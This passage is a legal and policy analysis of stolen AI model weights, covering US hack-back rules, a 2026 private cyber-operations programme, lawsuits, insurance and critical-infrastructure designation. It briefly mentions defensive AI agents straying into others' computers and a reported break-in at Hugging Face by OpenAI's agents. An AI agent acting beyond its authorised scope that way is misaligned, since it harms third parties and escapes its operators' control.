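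The main arguments for a looser rule are speed and scale. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that the private sector holds the vast majority of the world's online infrastructure. Private engineers are often the first to see an attack. The FBI spent 22 months on Volt Typhoon's botnet and cannot spend that long on every attack.

Misattribution is the most familiar objection. Sophisticated attackers routinely work through other people's hijacked machines, so the "attacker's server" may belong to a university or a hospital. Even a correctly identified server can share hardware with other users. Raghavan and colleagues point out that an operation against one virtual machine, a rented slice of a physical computer, may affect everyone else on that computer. A bystander who suffers enough loss can sue the defender under the CFAA.

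Retaliation is a greater worry when the attacker is a state. During the disruption of the Flax Typhoon botnet, hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, and gave up only when they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues observe that a private company would not have that protection. A frontier lab that provoked a foreign state would also still have valuable models that the state could steal or disrupt.

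Defensive AI agents add a further risk because they may follow an attacker across a network boundary without detecting that they have entered someone else's computer. Raghavan and colleagues warn that the agent's operator could then be liable under the CFAA. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that frontier labs face this risk.

Deletion would also help less than it appears to. In the slower version of the example, the provider cuts the connection after 72.5 gigabytes have reached the relay. At 1 gigabit a second, the intruder can forward that fragment in just under ten minutes. Even with full legal permission to hack back, a lab would have to identify the server, break in and delete the fragment within that time, and it still could not tell whether another copy existed.

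These objections are much weaker against beacons. A beacon that reports an address does little harm to a bystander and gives investigators a lead, so Congress could make beacons clearly lawful without permitting deletion or sabotage.

### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

The Trump administration raised expectations of a broader change. *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal in December 2025, described a draft strategy that would enlist private businesses against foreign adversaries who breached critical infrastructure. In the final version, released on 6 March 2026, the administration promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations*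 (2026). Cooper and colleagues note that the strategy's targets included military and intelligence adversaries.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then played down the idea. He said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", and that the administration wanted them to keep the government informed about threats, CyberScoop reported.

The memorandum President Trump signed on 12 August goes further than Cairncross's description but covers fewer enemies than the strategy. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme for vetted American companies to hack "cyber-enabled transnational criminal organizations". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), is mostly about scams, ransomware and sextortion,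 and cites $20.8 billion in reported consumer losses in 2025.

The memorandum does not define cyber-enabled crime, so the theft of model weights could qualify. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists economic espionage as a common example of such crime.

### How an operation gets approved

The National Coordination Center, part of the government's Homeland Security Task Force, runs the programme. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint one of its two executive directors. An operation goes through five stages:

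1. A private American company passes vetting and signs a contract with one of the two departments. The standards must cover its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, its staff and the security of its premises. Large and small companies must both be able to qualify.
2. The company gathers information about possible targets. It may sign commercial agreements with victims and with federal, state or local agencies, but it must disclose these agreements to the centre.
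3. It proposes an operation in a standard format that identifies the target.
4. The directors consult each other, and officials check that the plan will not disrupt the work of other agencies, including the military and the intelligence services. The directors must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts.
5. The company carries out the operation on the government's behalf and under its supervision. If it finds that it has strayed onto an American's computer or any system in the United States, it must stop and notify the centre immediately.

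The departments may also require a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which a company would forfeit if it broke its contract. This would probably deter a small company from carelessness, but it would cover little of the other tenants' losses if a mistaken operation shut down a data centre.

The programme allows two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, the company secretly enters a system without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information. The company may briefly disrupt the system if that is essential to getting in. A cyber effects operation manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems or the information on them. Finding the stolen weights on a foreign server would be surveillance, and deleting them would be an effects operation.

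The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to have a "critical outcome", meaning death, serious injury, or effects grave enough to count as a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Deleting one file is far below that level, but shutting down a building's power to reach the file might not be. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum leaves open whether anyone else in government could approve such an operation.

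The programme is therefore not hack-back in the usual sense, since victims can't act on their own initiative. The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad* draws the same distinction. The memorandum doesn't bar frontier labs from applying, but Cooper and Chertoff think defence contractors and specialist hacking firms are more likely to take part. A lab is more likely to give one of these companies information about its attacker. The memorandum gives the lab no new legal protection for doing so, which is another reason to care whether Congress renews the 2015 Sharing Act.

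### States, proxies and the presumption

The memorandum limits targets to foreign groups that are not institutionally part of a foreign government and do not take all their direction from one. A foreign intelligence service is plainly part of a government, so if American officials know that one is behind the example intrusion, they cannot use the programme against it, however strong the evidence of theft.

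Officials often don't know whether a foreign group is connected to a government. The memorandum requires them to presume that the group is independent unless "clear intelligence" establishes a connection, but it does not define that term. Its procedures must include a way to decide who qualifies as a target, following a classified annex.

| Who has the weights | May the programme target them? |
|---|---|
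| Officers of a foreign intelligence service | No, once clear intelligence identifies them |
| A company that works only on a government's orders | No, if clear intelligence shows this |
| A criminal gang that a government paid for this theft but that also chooses its own victims | Probably, because the government does not wholly direct it |
| A gang that a government shelters but does not direct | Yes |
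| A foreign group whose sponsor nobody can identify | Yes, under the presumption |

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* interprets the programme's definition as covering criminal groups with state support unless clear intelligence shows that a government wholly directs them. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even signal that the administration wants to disrupt proxies. The Next Web's headline that the programme excludes state-backed hackers is too broad if "state-backed" includes groups that a government only pays or shelters.

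Some attackers are hard to place in the table. The Next Web notes that Chinese and Iranian state hackers sometimes moonlight as criminals, so the same person may work for the government and also steal for profit. Mustang Panda, the PlugX group, is also hard to place. The FBI suspects that China paid the group, but payments alone would not prove that the government directs everything it does.

The presumption makes action possible when attribution is slow, but it also gives the programme its widest scope where officials know least about the target. A foreign government knows who its hackers are and won't feel bound by an American presumption. If a company attacked a unit that turned out to belong to a foreign army, that army's government would treat the attack as an American operation against its military. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that operations against criminals could escalate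 the campaigns that hostile states conduct alongside them.

The check with the intelligence agencies should catch some of these mistakes. Oddly, it also means that better intelligence about a state's role can remove a target from the programme's reach. Officials would then have to use the military or an intelligence agency, which may be appropriate in a confrontation with another state but adds delay.

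Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* also raises the risk of imitation, noting that 16 days after the memorandum, China revised its law on mobilising civilians and their resources for national defence. Such a revision takes far longer than 16 days to prepare, so the memorandum probably did not cause it.

### The untested legal basis

Because a president cannot repeal the CFAA by memorandum, the programme relies on section 1030(f), the Act's exemption for government agencies' "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity". The memorandum describes the programme in nearly the same words, as part of lawful operations by federal law enforcement, so that a company's hacking legally counts as the government's own activity.

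The argument is reasonable because agencies often act through contractors, and the required contract, written approval and supervision tie the company to the government. But the exemption mentions only agencies, and Cooper and Chertoff write that no court has squarely decided whether it protects a private company working for an agency. The activity must also be "lawfully authorized", a term the exemption doesn't define. Some operations might need a warrant to qualify.

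Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* states more confidently that companies with these contracts can legally do what the CFAA previously prohibited. That may describe the practical risk of prosecution fairly well, since the Justice Department is unlikely to charge a company for following its written instructions. It is less reassuring about civil claims, because a foreign hospital could sue without the department's agreement if the company destroyed its records by mistake. The protection also covers only what the directors approved, so a company whose AI agent went beyond the agreed target would struggle to call that government activity.

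### Progress since the October deadline

The directors had until 11 October to establish the operating procedures, and they may not approve any operation without them. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that on 15 October the administration was still appointing leaders, and that payment and legal protection for companies were unresolved. As far as is publicly known, no procedures have been published and no operation has been completed. Some of the procedures may stay secret because parts of them must follow the classified annex.

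In late November the White House announced that it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* gives no completion date and does not mention the private hacking programme. The Homeland Security Council has to coordinate the programme's procedures, so the reorganisation could help or delay them. The directors must submit their first status report to White House officials by 8 February 2027, but it may never be made public.

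Even before the deadline, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* judged that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". Three of the open questions could keep companies from joining:

- **Immunity.** Contractors can sometimes share the government's immunity from lawsuits, but Cooper and Chertoff note that the Supreme Court has recently refused it for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorise. It is unclear whether the immunity that protects federal officers from state prosecution extends to private companies. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, also doubt that companies can rely on immunity.
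- **Payment.** The memorandum does not say who pays for an operation. A company could not simply volunteer, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids federal employees to accept free services. A victim could pay for information-gathering under a commercial agreement, but that would raise the question of whether wealthy victims get their attackers dealt with first.
- **Foreign law.** An American contract does not excuse a crime under the law of the country where the server stands. That country could charge the company's staff and arrest them when they travel, or seize its local assets.

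### Countermeasures and what government may do abroad

International law allows a country to respond to another country's illegal act with a countermeasure, which is an act that would otherwise be illegal. Its purpose must be to make the other country stop and repair the harm. It must be proportionate, directed at the country responsible, and reversible as far as possible. It may not involve force, and the injured country should normally first demand an end to the violation, unless the matter is urgent.

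Only states may take countermeasures, because countermeasures enforce duties that states owe each other. When a foreign government unlawfully harms an American company, international law treats the United States as the injured party, so the government, not the company, decides whether to respond, negotiate or let the matter drop. If the United States directs a contractor to respond, the operation is legally an act of the United States, which is responsible for the contractor's mistakes.

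Even the government might lack grounds for a countermeasure over stolen weights. International law has no general ban on espionage, and countries disagree about whether secretly copying files from a computer abroad violates that country's sovereignty. If the theft broke no international obligation, the United States could still respond with sanctions or expulsions, which need no special justification. It could also delete the stolen copy and argue that entering the server holding it violated no obligation either.

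Government agencies can act abroad without a contractor. The NSA can look for the weights on a foreign server, and Cyber Command can disrupt the server with approval. The FBI is more useful where foreign police are friendly. Mondaq's *Declassified* describes the bureau's first unclassified cyber strategy, published in September 2026. The strategy includes court-authorised tools for remote surveillance and disruption, and it puts cyber specialists in American embassies to work with allied services.

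A lab can ask for any of this but cannot require it, and the agencies may have good reasons to refuse. If the NSA is already watching the server, deleting one file would alert the foreign service that someone has found the server, and the NSA could lose a source of warnings about attacks on dozens of other companies. An official might reasonably accept the lab's loss to protect that source, especially if the foreign service probably has a second copy.

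### When the lab finds its weights on a foreign server

Suppose the intruder used the faster connection and nobody cut it, so the whole model reached the relay by 8:13 p.m. on Friday. At 10 a.m. on Saturday, the American hosting company's logs show that the relay passed the file to a rented server in the Netherlands. A lab engineer finds that server's password in a script the intruder left behind.

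She cannot legally use it. Logging in to copy the file back would break the CFAA's first ban, and deleting the file would break the second. Either act would also expose her to prosecution under Dutch law. Being able to finish in a few minutes makes no legal difference. She should preserve the script and give it to the FBI.

The lab can then call the Dutch hosting company, which may suspend the customer under its terms of service. The lab's Dutch lawyers can ask a local court for an order. The FBI can ask the Dutch police to preserve or seize the server through the 24-hour contact network under the Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty both countries have joined. If the Dutch authorities agree to a joint operation, the argument about Dutch sovereignty no longer applies. These steps could begin on Saturday morning, although the lab controls only the first two.

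The August programme would add little. If the NSA can clearly link the server to a foreign intelligence service, the programme is not allowed to target it. If nobody can identify the customer, the presumption would allow an operation, but a contractor would still have to write a proposal and wait for the agencies' checks and written approval, for which the memorandum sets no time limit. The memorandum also requires the programme to respect America's international obligations, which makes an uninvited operation in an allied country hard to justify when the local police can seize the server.

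If the logs had instead led to a server in the attacker's own country, the local police and courts would probably not help, and only the American government would have a realistic lawful way to access the server. By then the foreign service would have had the model for nearly 14 hours. It could make a second copy in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link inside its own building. If it kept that copy on a network with no outside connection, it would still have the model after the first copy was deleted.

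## Losses and liability after an attack

If a foreign intelligence service steals a lab's model weights, several American laws let the lab sue whoever took them. But foreign states are usually immune from such suits, and their hackers are abroad and hard to reach. Customers, shareholders and regulators who blame the lab for the loss can more easily take legal action against it.

### Claims against the people who took the weights

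Trade-secret law is the best fit for a claim over stolen weights. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, which include theft, misrepresentation and espionage. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, and it must be valuable because others don't have it. Weights that a lab never releases should pass both tests. A court can order the thief to stop using the model and to pay the lab for its losses or hand over his gains, and it can triple the sum if the theft was wilful and malicious. The Act covers conduct abroad if some step in the theft took place in the United States, as the copying did in the example intrusion.

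The CFAA also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, and investigating an intrusion at a lab would cost far more. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court said the Act's definition of loss focuses on technological harm, such as corrupted files. A lab could probably recover its investigation costs under the CFAA but not the value of a stolen model.

Only prosecutors can use the espionage offence in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and it can be hard to prove that a thief expected a foreign government to benefit. Hals reports in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets* that in August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions from the January verdict against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for lack of proof that he expected the theft to benefit China's government. Ding's seven convictions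 for ordinary trade-secret theft stand.

Prosecutors had identified Ding and had his files and his application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he offered to help China build competitive computing power. The judge still found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026). Ding received 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). In the example, investigators might never learn who used the contractor's account.

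### Why foreign states are usually immune

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA) bars lawsuits against foreign states in American courts unless an exception applies. Hacking victims have mostly relied on two exceptions, neither of which has worked in the leading cases. One covers injury or property damage in the United States that a foreign official wrongfully causes, and the other covers a state's commercial activity.

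| Case | Alleged hacking | Why the court dismissed the claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017) | Spyware on the computer of an Ethiopian-born American | Part of the wrong took place abroad |
| *Democratic National Committee v. Russia* (2019) | Theft of the party's emails and documents | Part of the wrong took place abroad, and the hacking was not commercial |
| *Broidy v. Qatar* (2020) | Theft and leaking of an American critic's files | The hacking was a government policy choice, and it was not commercial |

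In *John Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, the victim opened an infected email attachment, and the spyware recorded what he and his family did on the computer. Judge Henderson held that the "entire tort", meaning the whole wrongful act as well as the injury, must occur in the United States. Ethiopia's intent to spy arose abroad, where someone also wrote and sent the program. She distinguished two earlier cases in which foreign agents had killed people in the United States.

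Routing an attack through an American relay server would probably not satisfy the entire tort rule. In the Qatar case, someone entered the victim's servers 178 times from addresses in Vermont, and the trial judge treated this as a continuation of hacking that began in Qatar. In *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, Hayward (2017) calls the Ethiopian decision a "dramatic, unexplained departure" from precedent. But the New York judge in the Russian case also applied the rule.

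The appeals court in *Broidy Capital Management v. State of Qatar* (Collins, 2020) avoided the question of location and relied on a clause that preserves immunity for "discretionary" functions. Nobody disputed that Qatari law lets government agents hack on official orders, and the court found no clear, enforceable rule of international law against it. The court therefore concluded that Qatar had a choice and made it for reasons of public policy. This ruling binds federal courts in California and is worse for a lab there than the Ethiopian ruling, because it could protect a foreign state even if its officer carried out the whole theft inside California.

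Collins left an opening by contrasting publishing a critic's files with stealing a "commercial rival's" trade secrets to use against that rival. If a state-owned company sold access to the stolen model, the lab could argue that the state had acted as a competitor, but the lab would have to prove that the product came from its weights. If an intelligence service kept the model for its own analysts, the case would be much more like the one against Qatar.

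*Overcoming Immunity Of Foreign Gov't Cyberattack Sponsors* (Goldman and Strong, 2020) argues that at least four exceptions to foreign state immunity could apply to state-backed hacking. The trial judge in the Qatar case suggested that Congress consider a new exception for cyberattacks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Elliott Broidy can't sue Qatar in the US over hacking* (2018). The main objection is that other countries could respond by letting their citizens sue the United States, whose agencies also break into foreign computers. Even a successful plaintiff would have trouble collecting because the FSIA separately protects most of a foreign state's property from seizure, so a new exception might lead to a public finding of responsibility more often than to compensation.

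### Suing private hackers and distillers

A private company that hacks for a government is easier to sue than the government itself. WhatsApp accused NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, of using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 devices. NSO claimed immunity because it worked for foreign governments. UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* explains that the court rejected this claim because NSO was not a "foreign state" as defined by the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA). In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million. The judge cut that to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again. The FSIA does cover companies that are majority-owned by a foreign state, so a lab would need to know who owns its attacker.

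For distillation, the obvious claim is breach of contract. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission* that Anthropic called the conduct of three Chinese developers a "violation of our terms of service". The lab would have to show who was behind the false names and that they trained a competing model on the answers. Damages would also be hard to establish, because the customer may have paid for every answer. An American judgment is also of little use against a company whose assets are all in China, where courts seldom enforce such judgments.

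Hacking law helps only in some cases. After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms alone is unlikely to violate the CFAA. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court in California held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A distiller that returned under new names after a ban would be in a similar position.

In September 2026 the FBI, NSA and CISA described large-scale distillation by Chinese companies as trade-secret theft, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That is an accusation rather than a court ruling. The Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering, and a distiller can argue that it learned only from answers the lab sold to everyone. The lab can cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which an appeals court said using a bot to take a huge number of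 insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could request a single quote. The lab's claim is stronger if the distiller tricks a model into revealing reasoning the lab hides from customers. OpenAI has accused people associated with the Chinese developer Moonshot of trying to do this.

### Indictments, sanctions and export restrictions

Judge John Koeltl dismissed the suit against Russia, writing that the remedies for such hostile acts are "state actions, including sanctions" (Wolfe (2019)). The victim can ask for these measures but does not control them, and rarely receives any money from them.

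An indictment names the hackers, publishes some of the evidence and makes it risky for them to travel. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Belgium did arrest Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aviation secrets. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2022, and he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

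The government can impose sanctions with less proof than it needs for a conviction. On 19 October 2026, about two months after Judge Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions, the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus, a start-up investor. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires significant trade-secret theft but no link to a foreign government. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

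The lower standard also makes mistakes more likely. MiraclePlus denies that it invested in Ding's company and says it received no warning (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). Retaliation is another risk. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that a week later China published draft rules that would let it restrict trade and investment by foreign companies it accuses of stealing Chinese secrets. An investment ban can hurt a start-up that needs foreign capital, but not an intelligence service, which doesn't rely on investors.

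Export restrictions may have the most practical effect, because a model needs advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required certain overseas data centres to get a licence before giving Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of advanced computing power. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) says that some operators that already provide this access have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

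The rule covers companies whether or not they have stolen anything, so it is not a penalty for theft. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a foreign service could probably find enough chips to use the stolen weights itself, although it would struggle to serve millions of customers.

### Claims against the lab

Customers have a weak claim if attackers stole only model weights, because federal courts require them to show a concrete injury. If the attackers also took customers' prompts and account details from a site that runs the model, customers can sue for breach of contract or negligence. California lets consumers claim roughly $100 to $800 each, without proving a loss, when poor security exposes certain kinds of personal data. A million such claims would total at least $100 million.

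Shareholders have a stronger case if they can point to a false statement. A lab that told investors its weights were safe from nation states, while its own staff reported otherwise, could face a securities fraud suit. Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the attorney general permits a delay for national security or public safety. Suits against directors for poor oversight are much harder to win. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed one over the SolarWinds hack because the shareholders had not shown that the directors acted in bad faith.

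People harmed by a stolen model would bring a new kind of claim if they sued the lab. Suppose a criminal gang obtains the weights from the foreign intelligence service that stole them and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the lab owed it a duty of care and could have foreseen both the theft and the gang's attack. Courts often refuse to hold one person responsible for a stranger's crime, and many do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the lab may have warned in its safety documents that a thief could use the model for cyberattacks, which would make it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

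Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a successful attack does not by itself make a lab negligent. A lab could fairly argue that no company can stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, but not if the attackers got in through a contractor's account that had no second login check. Matching other labs' security practices may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did not provide them.

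### Security duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest labs to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. A lab that breaks the law or fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act lets each lab choose its level of security and requires it to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

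The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires labs that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American lab with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $600 million.

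The voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act calls for labs to report within five days of learning that someone has taken their model weights. It expects labs to guard against insiders and non-state hackers, but lets each lab decide which other attackers to plan for. It is still unsettled whether the "adequate" cybersecurity the Act requires must be adequate against a foreign state. The lab is responsible for this security even when someone else owns the building, so it has to require it of its compute provider by contract.

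### Dividing the loss by contract

A compute provider normally promises to secure the building, the hardware and the network, and leaves the customer responsible for accounts and software. Standard cloud terms also cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year, and exclude lost profits. Most of the value of model weights to their developer is future profit, so when weights are stolen, the exclusion usually matters more than the cap.

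A large lab might negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability for security failures, and a fixed sum the provider must pay if weights leave through equipment it controls. The provider will resist, because a single claim could exceed its profit from the lease. The provider may also want the contract to treat a state-backed attack as an event beyond its control. The lab should accept that only where the provider has kept its promises, such as limiting outgoing traffic and answering alarms. Otherwise a provider that ignored an alarm could avoid liability because a foreign government was behind the attack.

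### Insurance and the problem of attribution

Most cyber insurance pays for investigators, lawyers, income lost when business is interrupted, and claims by customers. It usually excludes the lost value of stolen trade secrets. An insured lab would therefore bear most of the loss from a stolen model even if nobody suspected a state of being behind the theft.

In the leading insurance dispute over state attacks, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies after the NotPetya malware spread through its computers in 2017. The American government attributed the malware to Russia's military, and the insurers relied on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government. In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck. The insurers had to prove that the exclusion applied, and the court read it as requiring military action, which did not include an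 attack on an ordinary company's accounting software. The court therefore did not have to decide whether Russia was responsible. The parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required clearer exclusions in stand-alone cyber policies since March 2023. At a minimum, the policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying one lab's model would probably not cause either kind of impairment, though an insurer could argue that it impaired security capabilities if the armed forces relied on that model. Individual policies can exclude more.

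The policy must also say how the parties will attribute an attack. Under model wording from the Lloyd's Market Association, the insurer bears the burden of proof and both sides must consider objectively reasonable evidence, which may include an official government statement. If the lab blames a foreign state, that supports its defence against negligence claims and its request for sanctions, but it may also help the insurer refuse to pay. The best evidence may be classified, so the insurer could correctly identify the attacker but be unable to prove it.

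### The SAFETY Act and a possible liability shield

The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 limits liability for sellers of anti-terrorism products and services, including cybersecurity, that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. If an act of terrorism leads to lawsuits over an approved product, the seller is liable only up to the amount of insurance the department required. The Act does not require proof that the attacker had a political motive, so it does not automatically exclude state-backed attacks.

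But the attack must use methods designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss, and the secretary of homeland security must declare it an act of terrorism. No secretary is publicly known to have made such a declaration. A theft meant to stay secret fits the definition poorly, but an attack that wrecked several data centres would fit better, and a compute provider with an approved security programme might then benefit.

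A broader liability shield would protect any lab or provider that met a security standard. Ohio has had a modest version since 2018, which gives companies a defence to some data-breach claims if they follow a recognised security framework. Supporters can argue that a company cannot prevent the worst state attacks, so making it pay for them does not improve its security. A shield might also persuade a lab to adopt expensive protection that its competitors lack.

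The objection is that a company without liability will ignore harm to other people. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit on outgoing data costs a lab $50 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 3 to 1 percent. A theft would cost the lab $500 million and everyone else $5 billion.

- The limit saves the lab 2% × $500 million = $10 million a year.
- It saves other people 2% × $5 billion = $100 million a year.

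For society, the limit is well worth its cost, but a lab with unconditional immunity would save only $10 million by installing it, so it would not buy it. If immunity depended on installing the limit, the lab would buy it to escape an expected liability of $150 million (3% × $5 billion). Once the lab qualified, it would have little reason to buy the next useful measure until someone updated the standard.

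The calculation assumes that victims could recover all their losses. The hospital would probably struggle to recover anything, so current liability gives labs a weaker incentive than the $150 million figure suggests. For the same reason, a liability shield would be worth less to labs than its supporters may expect.

A law that shields AI labs from liability also has to provide for the people who suffer the losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, but it requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. Without such a fund, a shield for AI labs would leave a hospital to bear its own losses from an attack that used a lab's stolen model.

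The case for a liability shield is reasonable for top-priority state operations but weak for the routine ones that a lab can be expected to stop. Even a shield limited to top-priority operations needs a standard that outsiders can test. Level 5 exists only as a draft, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether its main measures work. Until that changes, ordinary negligence law is the better rule because it already excuses a company that took reasonable care.

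### What the example lab and its provider would pay

Suppose the foreign intelligence service steals the whole model. The lab spends $20 million on investigators and lawyers and loses $400 million in future business. Its insurance covers the investigation and legal costs above the first $2 million. Its contract with the provider excludes lost profits and caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, $150 million.

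| What happened | Lab bears | Provider pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief used the contractor's password, and the provider kept its promises | $402 million | Nothing | $18 million |
| The same, but the insurer proves that a state-attack exclusion applies | $420 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| The provider ignored its alarm, in breach of contract | $400 million | $20 million | Nothing, once the provider has paid |

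The dispute over who the hackers were affects $18 million, about 4 percent of the loss. The lab would gain more by negotiating a fixed payment for stolen weights than by winning that dispute. It would also have to deal on its own with the European Commission and with any investors or third parties who sued over its security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 would protect it from suits over monitoring its network, but not from a claim that it failed to secure the weights adequately.

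The compute provider lost no model, and the exclusion of lost profits protects it from most of the lab's claim. Its other tenants could still sue if it shut down their machines while stopping the thief, and its shareholders could sue if it had misled them about security. Under these terms, the provider would pay at most $20 million for ignoring the alarm, but it might owe much more for disconnecting the whole building by mistake.

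## Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

American law uses the term "critical infrastructure" for systems the country can't do without, and the president keeps a list of 16 sectors that contain them. AI isn't on the list. Adding it would give labs a government agency to plan with and a stronger claim to free help. It would not give that agency access to a lab's network, protect the lab from lawsuits or permit the lab to strike back at an attacker.

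### The definition and the four tests

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* defines critical infrastructure as physical and virtual systems "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The law on sectors uses the same definition, according to Counsel Stack's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*.

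The definition of critical infrastructure concerns the harm from losing the use of a system. If hackers shut down the serving systems that banks and federal agencies rely on, the damage might be debilitating. In the example intrusion, the foreign service copies the lab's model but shuts nothing down, so customers can still use it. A training cluster fits the definition even less well because nobody outside the lab depends on it yet, though it may hold the model a spy most wants. The best argument for designation is the danger of an outage, which has little to do with theft.

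The current critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water, financial services, communications and information technology, come from a memorandum President Biden signed in April 2024. Each has at least one lead agency, called a Sector Risk Management Agency. The Treasury leads for financial services, and CISA leads for eight sectors.

A president can change the list of critical infrastructure sectors without Congress, though the U.S. Code requires any designation to be published in the Federal Register. The annual defence act for 2021 required the secretary of homeland security to review the list and recommend changes, which led to CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report*. CISA proposed four tests for a new sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation applies them to AI, and the table lists its arguments alongside the main doubts.

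| CISA's test | Case for an AI sector | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assets provide common functions | Models, data centres, AI chips and delivery systems all exist to run AI | A chip factory and a chatbot company have different weaknesses |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Many services depend on a handful of models, so one failure could spread | Some customers could switch to another lab's model |
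| Existing arrangements don't manage the risks | No agency has authority over AI risks as a whole | Information technology is already a sector |
| The sector would benefit from coordination | No company can coordinate defence across all the industries that use AI | Labs can already get some of this help by asking |

CISA also proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy, but Biden's 2024 memorandum added neither as a sector. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, senior officials said that space was already too much a part of other sectors for a separate one to make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. The group replies that AI has no equivalent of the regulators that oversee space and faces unusual threats, such as stolen model weights and poisoned training data.

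The point about unusual threats is fair. But the group also shows at length that banks, power companies and government departments have built AI into their work, which is very close to the reason officials gave for refusing to designate space as critical infrastructure.

### What the existing sectors already cover

Much of the machinery around a model arguably belongs to a sector now.

| Part of AI infrastructure | Sector that arguably covers it | Lead agency |
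|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centres and serving systems | Information technology | CISA |
| AI chips | Information technology | CISA |
| Fibre lines and switches | Communications | CISA |
| Power plants and substations | Energy | Department of Energy |
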